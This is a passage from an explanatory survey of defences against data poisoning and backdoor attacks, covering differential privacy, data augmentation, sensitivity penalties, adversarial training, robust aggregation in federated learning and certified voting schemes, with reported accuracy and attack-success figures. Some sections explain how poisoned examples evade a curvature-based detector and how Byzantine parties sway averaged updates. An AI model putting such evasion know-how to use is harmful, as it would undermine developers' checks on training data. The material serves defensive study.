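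Oprea and Jagielski argue that differential privacy is not itself a defence. They attacked a classifier of handwritten 3s and 5s by inserting five mislabelled copies of one test image. They used a differentially private method that adds noise to the quantity training minimises, rather than to the gradients. With an ε of 1, accuracy on clean data fell from about 100% to 94.9%, and the attack raised the loss on the targeted image by 16.5 times as much as it did without a defence, in the median case. With a stricter ε of 0.5, accuracy fell to 91.4% and the loss rose 27 times as much.

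This does not contradict the theorem by Ma and colleagues, because the comparisons differ. The theorem compares private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data. Oprea and Jagielski compare against an ordinary model trained on clean data, so their measure combines the loss caused by the defence itself with the damage that poisoning still does. The images that were easiest to poison were also the ones that private models most often got wrong.

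Clipping without noise did better. With the best clipping limit, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.7%, and the attacked image was less vulnerable than under ordinary training in 60% of cases. A limit a quarter of that size lowered accuracy to 88% and made the typical image more vulnerable than under ordinary training.

Noise can help against backdoors, but it usually lowers accuracy. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found that more noise generally lowered both accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10. The trade-off between the two depended on the training settings. It was very poor in the tests by Gao and colleagues, where DP-SGD lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 70.7% on average, and attack success only from 97.2% to 75.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from about 76% to 24%.

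Razmi and colleagues had more success with methods that add noise only to the labels. These hide a person's label but not the rest of the record, so they need less noise. When relatively few images were poisoned, one such method, ALIBI, removed the backdoor's effect and was more accurate than the other private methods. It works by weakening the link between the trigger and its false label, so it would probably help less against clean-label attacks.

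### Mixing, cutting and distorting images

Developers routinely train image classifiers on altered copies of their data, a practice called augmentation, because it tends to improve accuracy. Some alterations also weaken the effect of poisoned examples. Mixup blends two random images and their labels, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% truck is labelled "70% dog, 30% truck". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and cutout blacks out a rectangle. Either can destroy part of a trigger. MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

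In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 against Gradient Matching, with 1% of the images poisoned. For the adaptive version of the attack, they prepared the poison using a model trained with the same defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Success of ordinary attack | Success of adaptive attack |
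|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixup | 91.5% | 45% | 72% |
| CutMix | 91.6% | 75% | 60% |
| Cutout | 91.6% | 60% | 81% |
| Mixup of four images | 87.5% | 5% | 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 86.1% | 5% | 20% |
| DP-SGD, little noise | 91.3% | 77% | 86% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 81.6% | 1% | 40% |

The claim in the title holds only for weak protection. Mixup, CutMix and cutout each reduced accuracy by less than a point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time. The two augmentations that reduced the ordinary attack's success rate to 5% lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 points. Each defence was run only 20 times, so a ten-point gap in attack success could be due to chance. Still, MaxUp was more accurate than the noisier version of DP-SGD and stopped the adaptive attack more often, so a developer who expects adaptive attackers and doesn't need privacy has little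 reason to choose DP-SGD here.

Borgnia and colleagues also report that CutMix raised accuracy by nine points while reducing a backdoor's success from 100% to 36%. Most of that gain came from preventing damage by the attack. They had put the trigger on every training image of one class, so the undefended model learned the trigger instead of the class and reached only 85% accuracy. When they put the trigger on a tenth of that class's images, accuracy was 94% without a defence and 95% with CutMix, and attack success fell from 57% to 23%.

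Augmentation can also contribute to a formal guarantee. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) combines mixup with random noise and proves that mixing *k* images makes the privacy guarantee at least *k* times stronger than noise alone would. Mixing four images would reduce an ε of 1 to 0.25 or less, which would lower the limit for ten poisoned examples from 22,000 to about 12. The limit still grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, but more slowly.

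### How poison gains influence and stays hidden

A backdoor works only if a small patch sharply changes the model's answer, so a developer can also try to make the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) analyses this defence using kernel ridge regression, a simpler method that can approximate a very wide neural network.

A kernel model scores a new input *x* by comparing it with every training example:

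f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

The kernel *k* measures similarity, from 1 for identical inputs down to nearly 0 for very different ones. Training chooses the weights α to fit the labels, and a setting λ keeps the weights small. Suppose the two classes have labels 1 and −1, and an attacker adds *m* almost identical examples with the label 1 that are unlike any clean example. By symmetry, each copy gets the same weight *a*. The equation that training solves for each copy is *ma* + *nλa* = 1, where *ma* is the model's score for that copy and *nλa* comes from the restriction on the weights. So *a* is 1/(*nλ* + *m*), and the *m* copies together raise the score of an input with the trigger by

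Δf = k × m/(nλ + m),

where *k* is that input's similarity to the poison.

If *k* is 1 and *nλ* is 50, one copy raises the score by 0.02, ten by 0.17, 50 by 0.5 and 500 by 0.91. The effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies at first, then levels off. If the clean data alone would give the input a score of −0.4, the 34th copy changes the answer. With *nλ* increased to 500, the attacker needs 334 copies. But the formula applies equally to genuine examples, so the single photograph of a rare bird also loses nine-tenths of its influence.

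Granziol then asks whether a defender could spot the poison by measuring how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. For a common kernel, *k* = exp(−*r*²/2ℓ²), where *r* is the distance between the triggered input and the poison, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. The poison produces unusually high curvature in one direction, equal to

(Δf)² × r²/ℓ⁴.

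When *r* equals ℓ, the poison has 61% of its maximum effect. If the attacker reduces *r* to a tenth of ℓ, the effect rises to 99.5% of the maximum, while the curvature becomes 37 times smaller. This happens because the poison creates a peak in the model's score. The slope is zero at the top of the peak, where the score is highest, and the test relies on slope to detect poison. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime, in which poison works well but the test cannot detect it.

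The proof covers falsely labelled poison that forms a single tight cluster, and it keeps only the part of the curvature that depends on the slope. The omitted part is almost the same in every direction near the peak, so it would not help identify the trigger. In experiments with neural networks, attacks also began to succeed at lower poison fractions than the warning sign needed to appear. The test differs from the spectral signatures filter, which examines how internal representations vary between examples.

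### The price of a less sensitive model

The defence adds a penalty to the loss, κ × ‖∇ₓL‖², where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. The penalty is high when a small change in the pixels would greatly change the loss. Calculating it adds computation at every training step. Granziol tested three penalty strengths on a network with a poison fraction of 2%, training it for either 90 or 450 epochs (passes through the data). All runs also used augmentation.

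| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

With 90 epochs of training, raising the penalty from its weakest to its strongest level lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and almost eliminated the attack. The table has no result for training without the penalty, so we can't tell from it how much the defence lowers accuracy overall.

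The table's caption doesn't name the dataset either. The table appears next to results for CIFAR-100, but its accuracies fit CIFAR-10 better. Using a network of the same family without a defence, Gao and colleagues reached about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100. A model trained under a heavy penalty is unlikely to beat the CIFAR-100 figure by eight points.

Granziol recommends combining the penalty with longer training and reports evidence that this improves the Pareto front. The improvement is real but of little use to a defender. Training for 450 epochs with the middle penalty gave higher accuracy than 90 epochs with the weakest one (82.28% against 80.85%) and almost the same attack success rate. Training for 450 epochs with the weakest penalty gave higher accuracy than any 90-epoch run. But the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three of these models. The only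 model that resisted it was trained for 90 epochs, and extending training to 450 epochs with the same penalty raised attack success from 6.63% to 70.68%. An even stronger penalty might make longer training worthwhile, but the table doesn't include one.

The strongest penalty may therefore have delayed the backdoor more than it prevented it. Granziol proves that the penalty steadily reduces the model's sensitivity in the direction of the poison. However, the proof covers only the penalty's own effect and leaves out the effect of training on the labels, which still pushes the model to learn the trigger.

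Granziol calls the trade-off between safety and performance "unavoidable", based on a theorem about the kernel model, where the penalty acts like an increase in the length scale ℓ. According to the theorem, a longer length scale always makes the model fit its training labels less closely. Even if this were true, accuracy on new data would not have to fall, because a model that stops fitting mislabelled examples fits its training data worse but may classify new inputs better.

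A longer length scale ℓ does not always worsen the fit to the training data. Suppose there are two classes of 50 images, the images within each class are similar, and the classes are far apart. Set the term that restricts the weights to 1. If ℓ is much shorter than the distance between any two images, the model treats each image as similar only to itself, and its score for that image is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, of the correct value. If ℓ is long enough to span a class but not to reach the other one, all 50 images in the class contribute to each other's scores, and the score rises to 50/51, or 98%, of the correct value. The model will also classify new images better. The fit worsens only when ℓ is long enough to blur the classes together. How much the penalty reduces accuracy therefore depends on how much fine detail matters, which is probably most for rare subpopulations that occupy small regions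 of their own.

Experiments with a related sensitivity penalty, Lipschitz regularisation, also count against the claim that losing accuracy is unavoidable. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) reports that on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the penalty lowered the backdoor attack's success rate from 17.2% to 5.7%, while accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell from 90% to 88.2% and the attack's success rate rose from 64.1% to 75.6%.

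### When resisting altered inputs makes backdoors worse

Weng and colleagues mainly studied adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion. At each step, the software searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the loss, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. Adversarial training might seem likely to stop backdoors too, since a trigger is also a small change to an image.

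Adversarial training can make models more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. In one study, researchers added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all from one class and with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9%. It also raised accuracy on maliciously altered images from 0% to 48.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 90% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 3.9% to 65.4%.

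Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint patterns that small changes can disrupt and to rely on bold, stable ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) suggested that this was the real finding and that presenting it as a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness was confusing. Some later defences benefit from the effect. One method reconstructs likely triggers from a finished model and retrains the model to ignore them. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it left attack success at 39.3% after ordinary training with false labels, but at 1.2% after adversarial training with correct labels.

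Gao and colleagues showed that the result depends on the(type) and size of the changes the model is trained to resist. When they trained on images with altered pixel brightness, raising the limit on the alterations at first made a sticker backdoor more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found. At a limit of 12/255 of the brightness range, the attack worked every time and accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255 the attack almost stopped working, but accuracy fell to about 70%. Training on the most harmful small shifts in pixel position worked much better, reducing attack success to 3% with an accuracy of 84%. Random shifts that reduced accuracy by the same amount left attack success at 45%, so searching for the most harmful shifts was worth the extra computation.

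Shifting pixels did not work well against a faint picture blended into the whole image, whereas small brightness changes did. Since a defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined the two. These are the averages over seven backdoors on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| DP-SGD | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| ABL | 80.5% | 61.2% |
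| Combined adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Repair with trusted images (NAD) | 88.2% | 7.8% |

Without trusted data, the combined method was by far the best of these defences, but it lowered accuracy by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on CIFAR-100. NAD, which retrains the finished model on a small trusted set, roughly halved the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 but slightly weakened the protection.

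Other results are mixed. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training kept backdoor success at 5% or less where ordinary training allowed 100%, and accuracy hardly fell when there was little poison. But *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a newer backdoor, Grond, whose trigger is a kind of adversarial change. Adversarial training made three types of network more robust to altered inputs but did not reduce Grond's success. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) concludes from the earlier studies that models that resist certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. A developer who uses adversarial training against evasion therefore has to test for backdoors separately, using several kinds of trigger and both false and correct labels.

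## Combining model updates from many parties

Most of the defences described so far need access to the training examples, or at least to each example's gradient. Hospitals that want to build a diagnostic model together may be unable to give anyone that access, because privacy law restricts the sharing of patient records. Federated learning lets them train a shared model while the records stay where they are. Training proceeds in rounds:

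1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital works out from its own records how the parameters should change, and sends this list of changes, called an update, to the server.
3. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and adjusts the model.

The server can't check an update against the records used to compute it. An attacker may have poisoned a hospital's records, or may control the hospital's computer and send any numbers they choose. Computer scientists call a party that can behave arbitrarily "Byzantine", after a puzzle about disloyal generals.

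### How one false update dominates an average

Suppose seven hospitals train a model with only two parameters and send these updates in one round:

| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parameter | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Second parameter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

All seven hospitals are honest. A to F treat similar patients, while G specialises in a rare disease. The hospitals' average update is 0.71 for the first parameter and 0.60 for the second.

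Now an intruder takes over hospital F and wants the average for the first parameter to be −1. The other six numbers add up to 4, so the intruder sends −11, and the average becomes (4 − 11)/7 = −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single attacker can do this for any target and any number of parties. Giving the parties different weights doesn't help unless the attacker's weight is zero. Hitting an exact target requires knowing the other updates, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send a huge number.

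### Three robust rules

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. For the honest updates in the table, it gives 1.0 and 0.2.

The server can also apply a trimmed mean to each parameter. To allow for up to *f* attackers among *n* hospitals, it discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the rest. With *f* set to 1, it averages the middle five values and gets 0.96 and 0.24.

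Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one complete update:

1. For each update, calculate the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest of these distances. With seven hospitals and *f* set to 1, that means the four smallest.
3. Use the update with the lowest total and discard the rest.

Hospital A has the lowest total, 0.12, so the server uses its update. G has the highest, about 46. Krum ignores the largest distances because two attackers could otherwise work together. One would send an extreme update that shifts the centre of the group, and the other would send an update at the new centre. Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so with seven hospitals it covers at most two attackers.

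| Rule | All seven honest | Intruder at F sends −11 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.71 and 0.60 | −1.00 and 0.60 |
| Median | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.90 and 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.96 and 0.24 | 0.56 and 0.24 |
| Krum | 1.00 and 0.20 | 1.00 and 0.20 |

All three rules stop the attack, but they also remove most of G's influence when nobody is attacking. The trimmed mean discards both of G's numbers, and the median is the same as it would have been without G. The second parameter rises by 0.20 or 0.24 instead of 0.60. If this happens in every round, the model will learn very little about the rare disease, even though G's records may be the only ones that cover it.

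### Why some error is unavoidable

Krum's guarantee assumes that all honest parties draw their data from the same source. In that case, more data reduces the harm that attackers can do. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean. It shows that, with the trimmed mean, the error attackers cause shrinks with the square root of the number of examples each party holds.

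This changes when the parties differ. Suppose the server receives the seven original updates and it is known that at most one hospital is malicious. The correct value for the second parameter is 0.60 if G is honest and 0.20, the average of the other six, if G is the attacker. The updates are the same in both cases, so the safest choice is 0.40, which is wrong by 0.20 either way. More records would make each hospital's numbers more precise but would not show whether G is honest.

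Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a general version of this. Let *V* be the average squared distance between the honest parties' updates and their mean. In the worst case, every training method has an error of at least a constant times

(*f*/*n*) × *V*.

Doubling the attackers' share doubles this minimum, and doubling the distances between honest updates quadruples it. Longer training does not reduce it.

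The limit need not apply if one model can fit every honest party's data. In that case, the honest updates all shrink towards zero as training nears its end, so a false update becomes easy to see. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model if there are few enough attackers, and they believe most large models can fit the data this well. For the hospitals, this would mean a model that fits G's rare cases as well as everyone else's.

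The attacker may also be weaker than the theorem assumes. Someone who changes the labels in a hospital's records but doesn't control its software can only send an update that the normal procedure calculates from those records. This limits how far the update can be from the others. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in this case, the ordinary average has a better guarantee than the leading robust rules if the parties' data differ enough. Robust rules are therefore most useful against an attacker who controls a party's computer, and may do more harm than good against one who only changes labels.

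### Measured losses

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, each rarer than the one before, divided among 20 parties, none of them malicious. In a second experiment, all digits were equally common and five of 25 parties were attackers. The table gives accuracy in percent and adds two rules, the geometric median discussed earlier and centred clipping.

| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, differing data | Same, with bucketing | Mimic attack, differing data | Same, with bucketing |
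|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When the parties held similar data, the robust rules lost at most about a point of accuracy. When their data differed and there was no attack, the median rule lost 18 points. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models that scored below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits.

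In the mimic attack, the attackers all copy the updates of one honest party. Nobody can identify the copies by inspecting them, because they are identical to a real update. The copies make that party look typical, so the robust rules give the other honest parties even less influence. Under this attack, ordinary averaging produced a more accurate model than any of the robust rules.

Bucketing reduces the problem. The server puts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, so an unusual update stands out less. However, an attacker's update also spoils any honest update it is averaged with. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing can multiply the attackers' share by the size of the groups, and that it does not always make the updates more alike. If seven hospitals are grouped in pairs, they form three pairs and one group with a single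 member. Two attackers can then spoil two of the four averages, which leaves no honest majority.

Centred clipping did best. The server starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, moves any update that lies more than a set distance from it back to that distance, and then averages all the updates. In the hospital example, a guess of 1.0 and 0.2 and a limit of 1 would give a result of 0.92 and 0.32. Hospital G keeps some influence, while no attacker can move the result by more than 1/7. The limit is hard to choose because it depends on how much honest updates differ.

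As with filters, worst-group accuracy can fall much further than overall accuracy. In the appendix to their study of EPIC, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three defences with ordinary averaging. The server chose ten of 100 users in each round. The trimmed mean discarded 40% of the values for each parameter, the two highest and the two lowest. Another defence, SparseFed, changed fewer than 5% of the parameters in each round.

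| Defence | Loss in worst-group accuracy | Loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 points | None |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 | 10.6 |
| SparseFed | 42.7 | 19.0 |
| SparseFed, minority examples held by 10% of users | 55.1 | 12.3 |

With the median, the worst-served group lost almost 24 points of accuracy, while overall accuracy did not fall. In the first three rows, every user had the same mix of data, so a minority can lose accuracy even when no single party's data is unusual. The SparseFed figures vary too much to rank, with standard deviations of more than 20 points for worst-group accuracy. The appendix doesn't name the dataset, so it is hard to judge how far these losses would carry over to other systems.

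*FedPCA* (2025) reports that parties with rare examples can be confused with parties with mislabelled ones, just as the examples themselves can, because both kinds of party have a high loss.

### Why privacy makes inspection harder

Federated learning keeps records inside each hospital, but a server can sometimes reconstruct individual records from the updates it receives. The two main protections against this both interfere with robust rules for combining updates.

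Secure aggregation reveals only the total of the updates to the server. In one version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel in the total, but each separate update looks random. The server therefore cannot see that F sent −11, or calculate a median or a Krum score, which require individual values. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but cannot stop a party from submitting a malicious update.

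The other protection is differential privacy. If the hospitals don't trust the server, each must add noise to its own update before sending it. In the example, the second numbers from A to F all lie between 0 and 0.4, so a false value of 3 would stand out. It would no longer stand out if each hospital added noise with a standard deviation of 3.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the combined cost. They assume that the server follows the procedure but may try to learn about patients, so each hospital must protect every record from it. If each hospital has *m* records and the model has *d* parameters, the error is at least roughly

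*d*/(ε²*nm*²) + (*f*/*n*) × 1/(ε²*m*²) + (*f*/*n*) × *V*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the third is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is an extra cost of having both. Doubling the number of records per hospital divides the first two terms by four but leaves the third unchanged.

The middle term equals the first term, the error from privacy alone, multiplied by *f*/*d*. With ten attackers and a million parameters, it is only 1/100,000 of the first term. SMEA is the only rule that Allouah and colleagues proved could keep it this small, but it has to examine every possible group of *n* − *f* updates. Seven hospitals with two attackers give 21 such groups, and 100 hospitals with ten attackers give about 17 trillion. For standard rules such as the median, the guaranteed bound on the middle term is *d* times larger, or *f* times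 the first term.

Privacy and robustness conflict largely when the parties don't trust the server. A trusted server can inspect the original updates and add noise only to the combined result. Earlier research found that privacy and robustness help each other in this case, which makes sense because both limit any one party's influence.

### Recent attempts to narrow the conflict

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduces CafCor, a method that reduces the accuracy lost to noise without requiring a trusted server. Each pair of parties shares a secret and uses it to generate noise that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server receives noisy updates, but most of the noise cancels when it combines them. Noise shared with an attacker may not cancel, so the loss of accuracy rises with the number of attackers.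 The server combines the updates with a fast filter based on the high-dimensional one described earlier.

With 100 parties and five attackers, CafCor's error due to noise is in theory about six times that of a trusted server, compared with 100 times when each party adds independent noise. In a test with similar data at every honest party, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as a trusted server with no attackers. With independent noise, accuracy was around 30% or less. However, CafCor's ε was 27.8, which allows one party's data to make an outcome about a trillion times as likely. Its accuracy fell by eight points when the attackers shared their secrets with the server.

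Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied training with a trusted server and a privacy guarantee that covers each party's entire dataset. They found that if *f* of the *n* parties are malicious, the loss of accuracy from privacy grows by a factor of only about 1 + *f*/*n*, or 1.25 if a quarter are malicious. Their method blends each update with the previous round's result before taking the trimmed mean. Replacing one party's data then changes the outcome less, so the server can add less noise. The method matches the theoretical limit, up to constants, for a class of simple models that does not include neural networks.

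These results are less encouraging for hospitals than they look. The error due to noise falls with the square of the number of parties, and Xiang and colleagues tested their method with 1,000. With seven hospitals, that error would be about 20,000 times larger. The error due to differences between honest parties also remains. Xiang and colleagues argue that a server in healthcare or finance is a trusted intermediary because it is legally accountable, but Allouah and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such trust may not be realistic in those fields.

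Cryptography can let servers apply robust rules without seeing the updates. *ByzSFL* (2025) divides the work between two servers, and *PRoVeFL* (2026) has several servers calculate on encrypted updates, which stay private unless all the servers collude. Neither approach needs noise to hide updates from the servers, though the finished model can still reveal something about the training records. The main drawback is the amount of computation, which Xiang and colleagues call prohibitive for robust rules.

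*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a way for a server to prove that it applied a filter correctly without revealing which updates it rejected, or even how many. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn how to stay just within the filter's threshold. But it would also prevent hospital G from finding out that the server was discarding its updates.

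## Guaranteed defences that train many models and take a vote

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned. The robust rules for combining updates protect a shared model in general, but they provide no such guarantee for individual predictions. Differential privacy does provide a guarantee, but its limit on the effect of poisoned examples grows exponentially with their number, and in the earlier calculation seven were enough to make it useless. If many models vote on each answer, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, and it requires no assumption about what the poison looks like.

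### How the vote works

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to DPA:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all *k* models and return the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

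The fixed rule is essential because it ensures that adding or removing one image changes only one part, and therefore only one model. If the parts were filled in order of arrival, an attacker who inserted one image at the start could push every later image into a different part and so change every model. Training also has to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

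The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose the winning class has *A* votes and the runner-up has *B*. One added or removed example can change at most one vote, and the worst it can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After *r* such changes the lead has shrunk by at most 2*r*, so the answer is safe for any *r* up to

(*A* − *B* − *t*)/2, rounded down,

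where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

With 50,000 images split into 50 parts, each model trains on about 1,000 images. Suppose 34 models vote "dog", 10 vote "cat" and six vote for other classes. "Dog" leads "cat" by 24 votes, so 12 well-placed poisoned images could tie the two classes at 22 votes each. The certificate is therefore 12 images if "dog" wins ties and 11 if "cat" does. Altering an existing image counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the certificate covers only five or six altered images.

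The owner can calculate the certificate from data that already contain poison. A certificate of 12 then means that removing any 12 poisoned images would not change the answer. The answer can still be wrong, because 34 models can make the same mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the vote is correct and the certificate covers a given number of poisoned examples.

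Twelve images are 0.024% of 50,000, while many of the attacks described earlier poisoned 1%. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models tolerates no more than 25 added images. A developer who wants a larger certificate must split the training data into more parts, which leaves less data for each model.

### More parts, weaker models

Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. The median certificate in the table is the number of added or removed images at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The undefended figures are only roughly comparable because they come from the augmentation and adversarial-training experiments described earlier, which used different networks.

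| Parts | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 50,000 | 92–94% | – | – |
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting recovers some of the accuracy that the separate models lose, but the guaranteed defence still lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. When the training data is split into 1,000 parts, the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack, so there is no median certificate.

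More parts help only if the owner expects a larger attack. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) repeated the experiment in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Against ten poisoned images, certified accuracy was 46.4% with 50 parts and 44.3% with 250. Against 20 poisoned images, it was 19.4% with 50 parts and 34.0% with 250.

On easy tasks the trade-off is much better. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi split the training set into 1,200 parts of 50 images each. The vote was right 95.9% of the time, with a median certificate of 448 images, or 0.7% of the training set. The trade-off was worse for German traffic signs, which have 43 classes. Accuracy fell from 89.2% with 50 parts to 55.9% with 100, where each model trained on only about nine images per class.

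*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) directly compares aggregation defences with an undefended model on 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column follows from the formula for a unanimous vote.

| Parts | Clean accuracy | Most poisoned images a certificate could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 52.5% | 0 |
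| 3 | 35.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 8 |

Guaranteeing the vote against a single poisoned image among more than a million lowers accuracy by almost 17 points. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks when they split the data into more parts, but this explains little of the loss. The networks in the four-part vote were half as wide as the undefended one, and a network of that width trained on all the data lost only 1.8 points. The loss was smaller on an easier task, in which the model could name 100 classes and only one had to be right. Accuracy on that task fell from 97.0% to between 92.7% and 83.2%.

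Real attacks may fail even with many more poisoned examples than the certified number, because one poisoned example rarely controls a whole model. In the same study, a backdoor with a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended model and 0.4% of the time against a vote of 16 models. Each of the 16 received the same proportion of poisoned images as the undefended model but a much smaller number, too few to learn such a faint pattern. A bold trigger covering a sixteenth of the image was easier to learn. The vote reduced its success from 70% to 23% with 32 poisoned images, but made almost no difference with 3,843. Splitting the data presumably makes faint genuine patterns harder to learn too.

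### Overlapping parts, random samples and noise

Wang, Levine and Feizi's Finite Aggregation obtains larger certificates without giving each model less data. It splits the data into *kd* small parts instead of *k*, and copies each part into *d* different training sets. It then trains *kd* models, each on about 1/*k* of the data as before. A poisoned example reaches *d* of these models, which is still 1/*k* of the votes.

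The gain comes from checking how those *d* models vote. DPA has to assume that each poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into one for the runner-up. Suppose that 32 models share an example, and 22 of them vote "dog", six vote "cat" and four vote for something else. Switching a "dog" vote to "cat" reduces the lead by two, and switching one of the four other votes reduces it by one. The six models that already vote "cat" can't reduce it further, so poisoning the example can reduce the lead by at most 22 × 2 + 4 = 48 votes, instead of 64. An attacker would choose the parts where the damage is greatest, so the certificate adds up the worst cases. On CIFAR-10 with *k* at 50 and *d* at 32, certified accuracy against ten poisoned images rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and clean accuracy did not fall. However, the developer had to train 1,600 models instead of 50.

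Bagging draws each model's training set at random from the full data, and an example can appear in many sets or several times in one. If 12 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each model trains on 1,000 random draws, about 21% of the models will have at least one poisoned image in their training sets, compared with at most 24% under DPA. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a certificate for this method and reports a certified accuracy of 91.1% on handwritten digits when an attacker changes 100 examples. But the proof concerns the average over all possible random draws, and a developer can train models on only some of them, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang, Levine and Feizi point out that these chances add up in a service that answers questions indefinitely.

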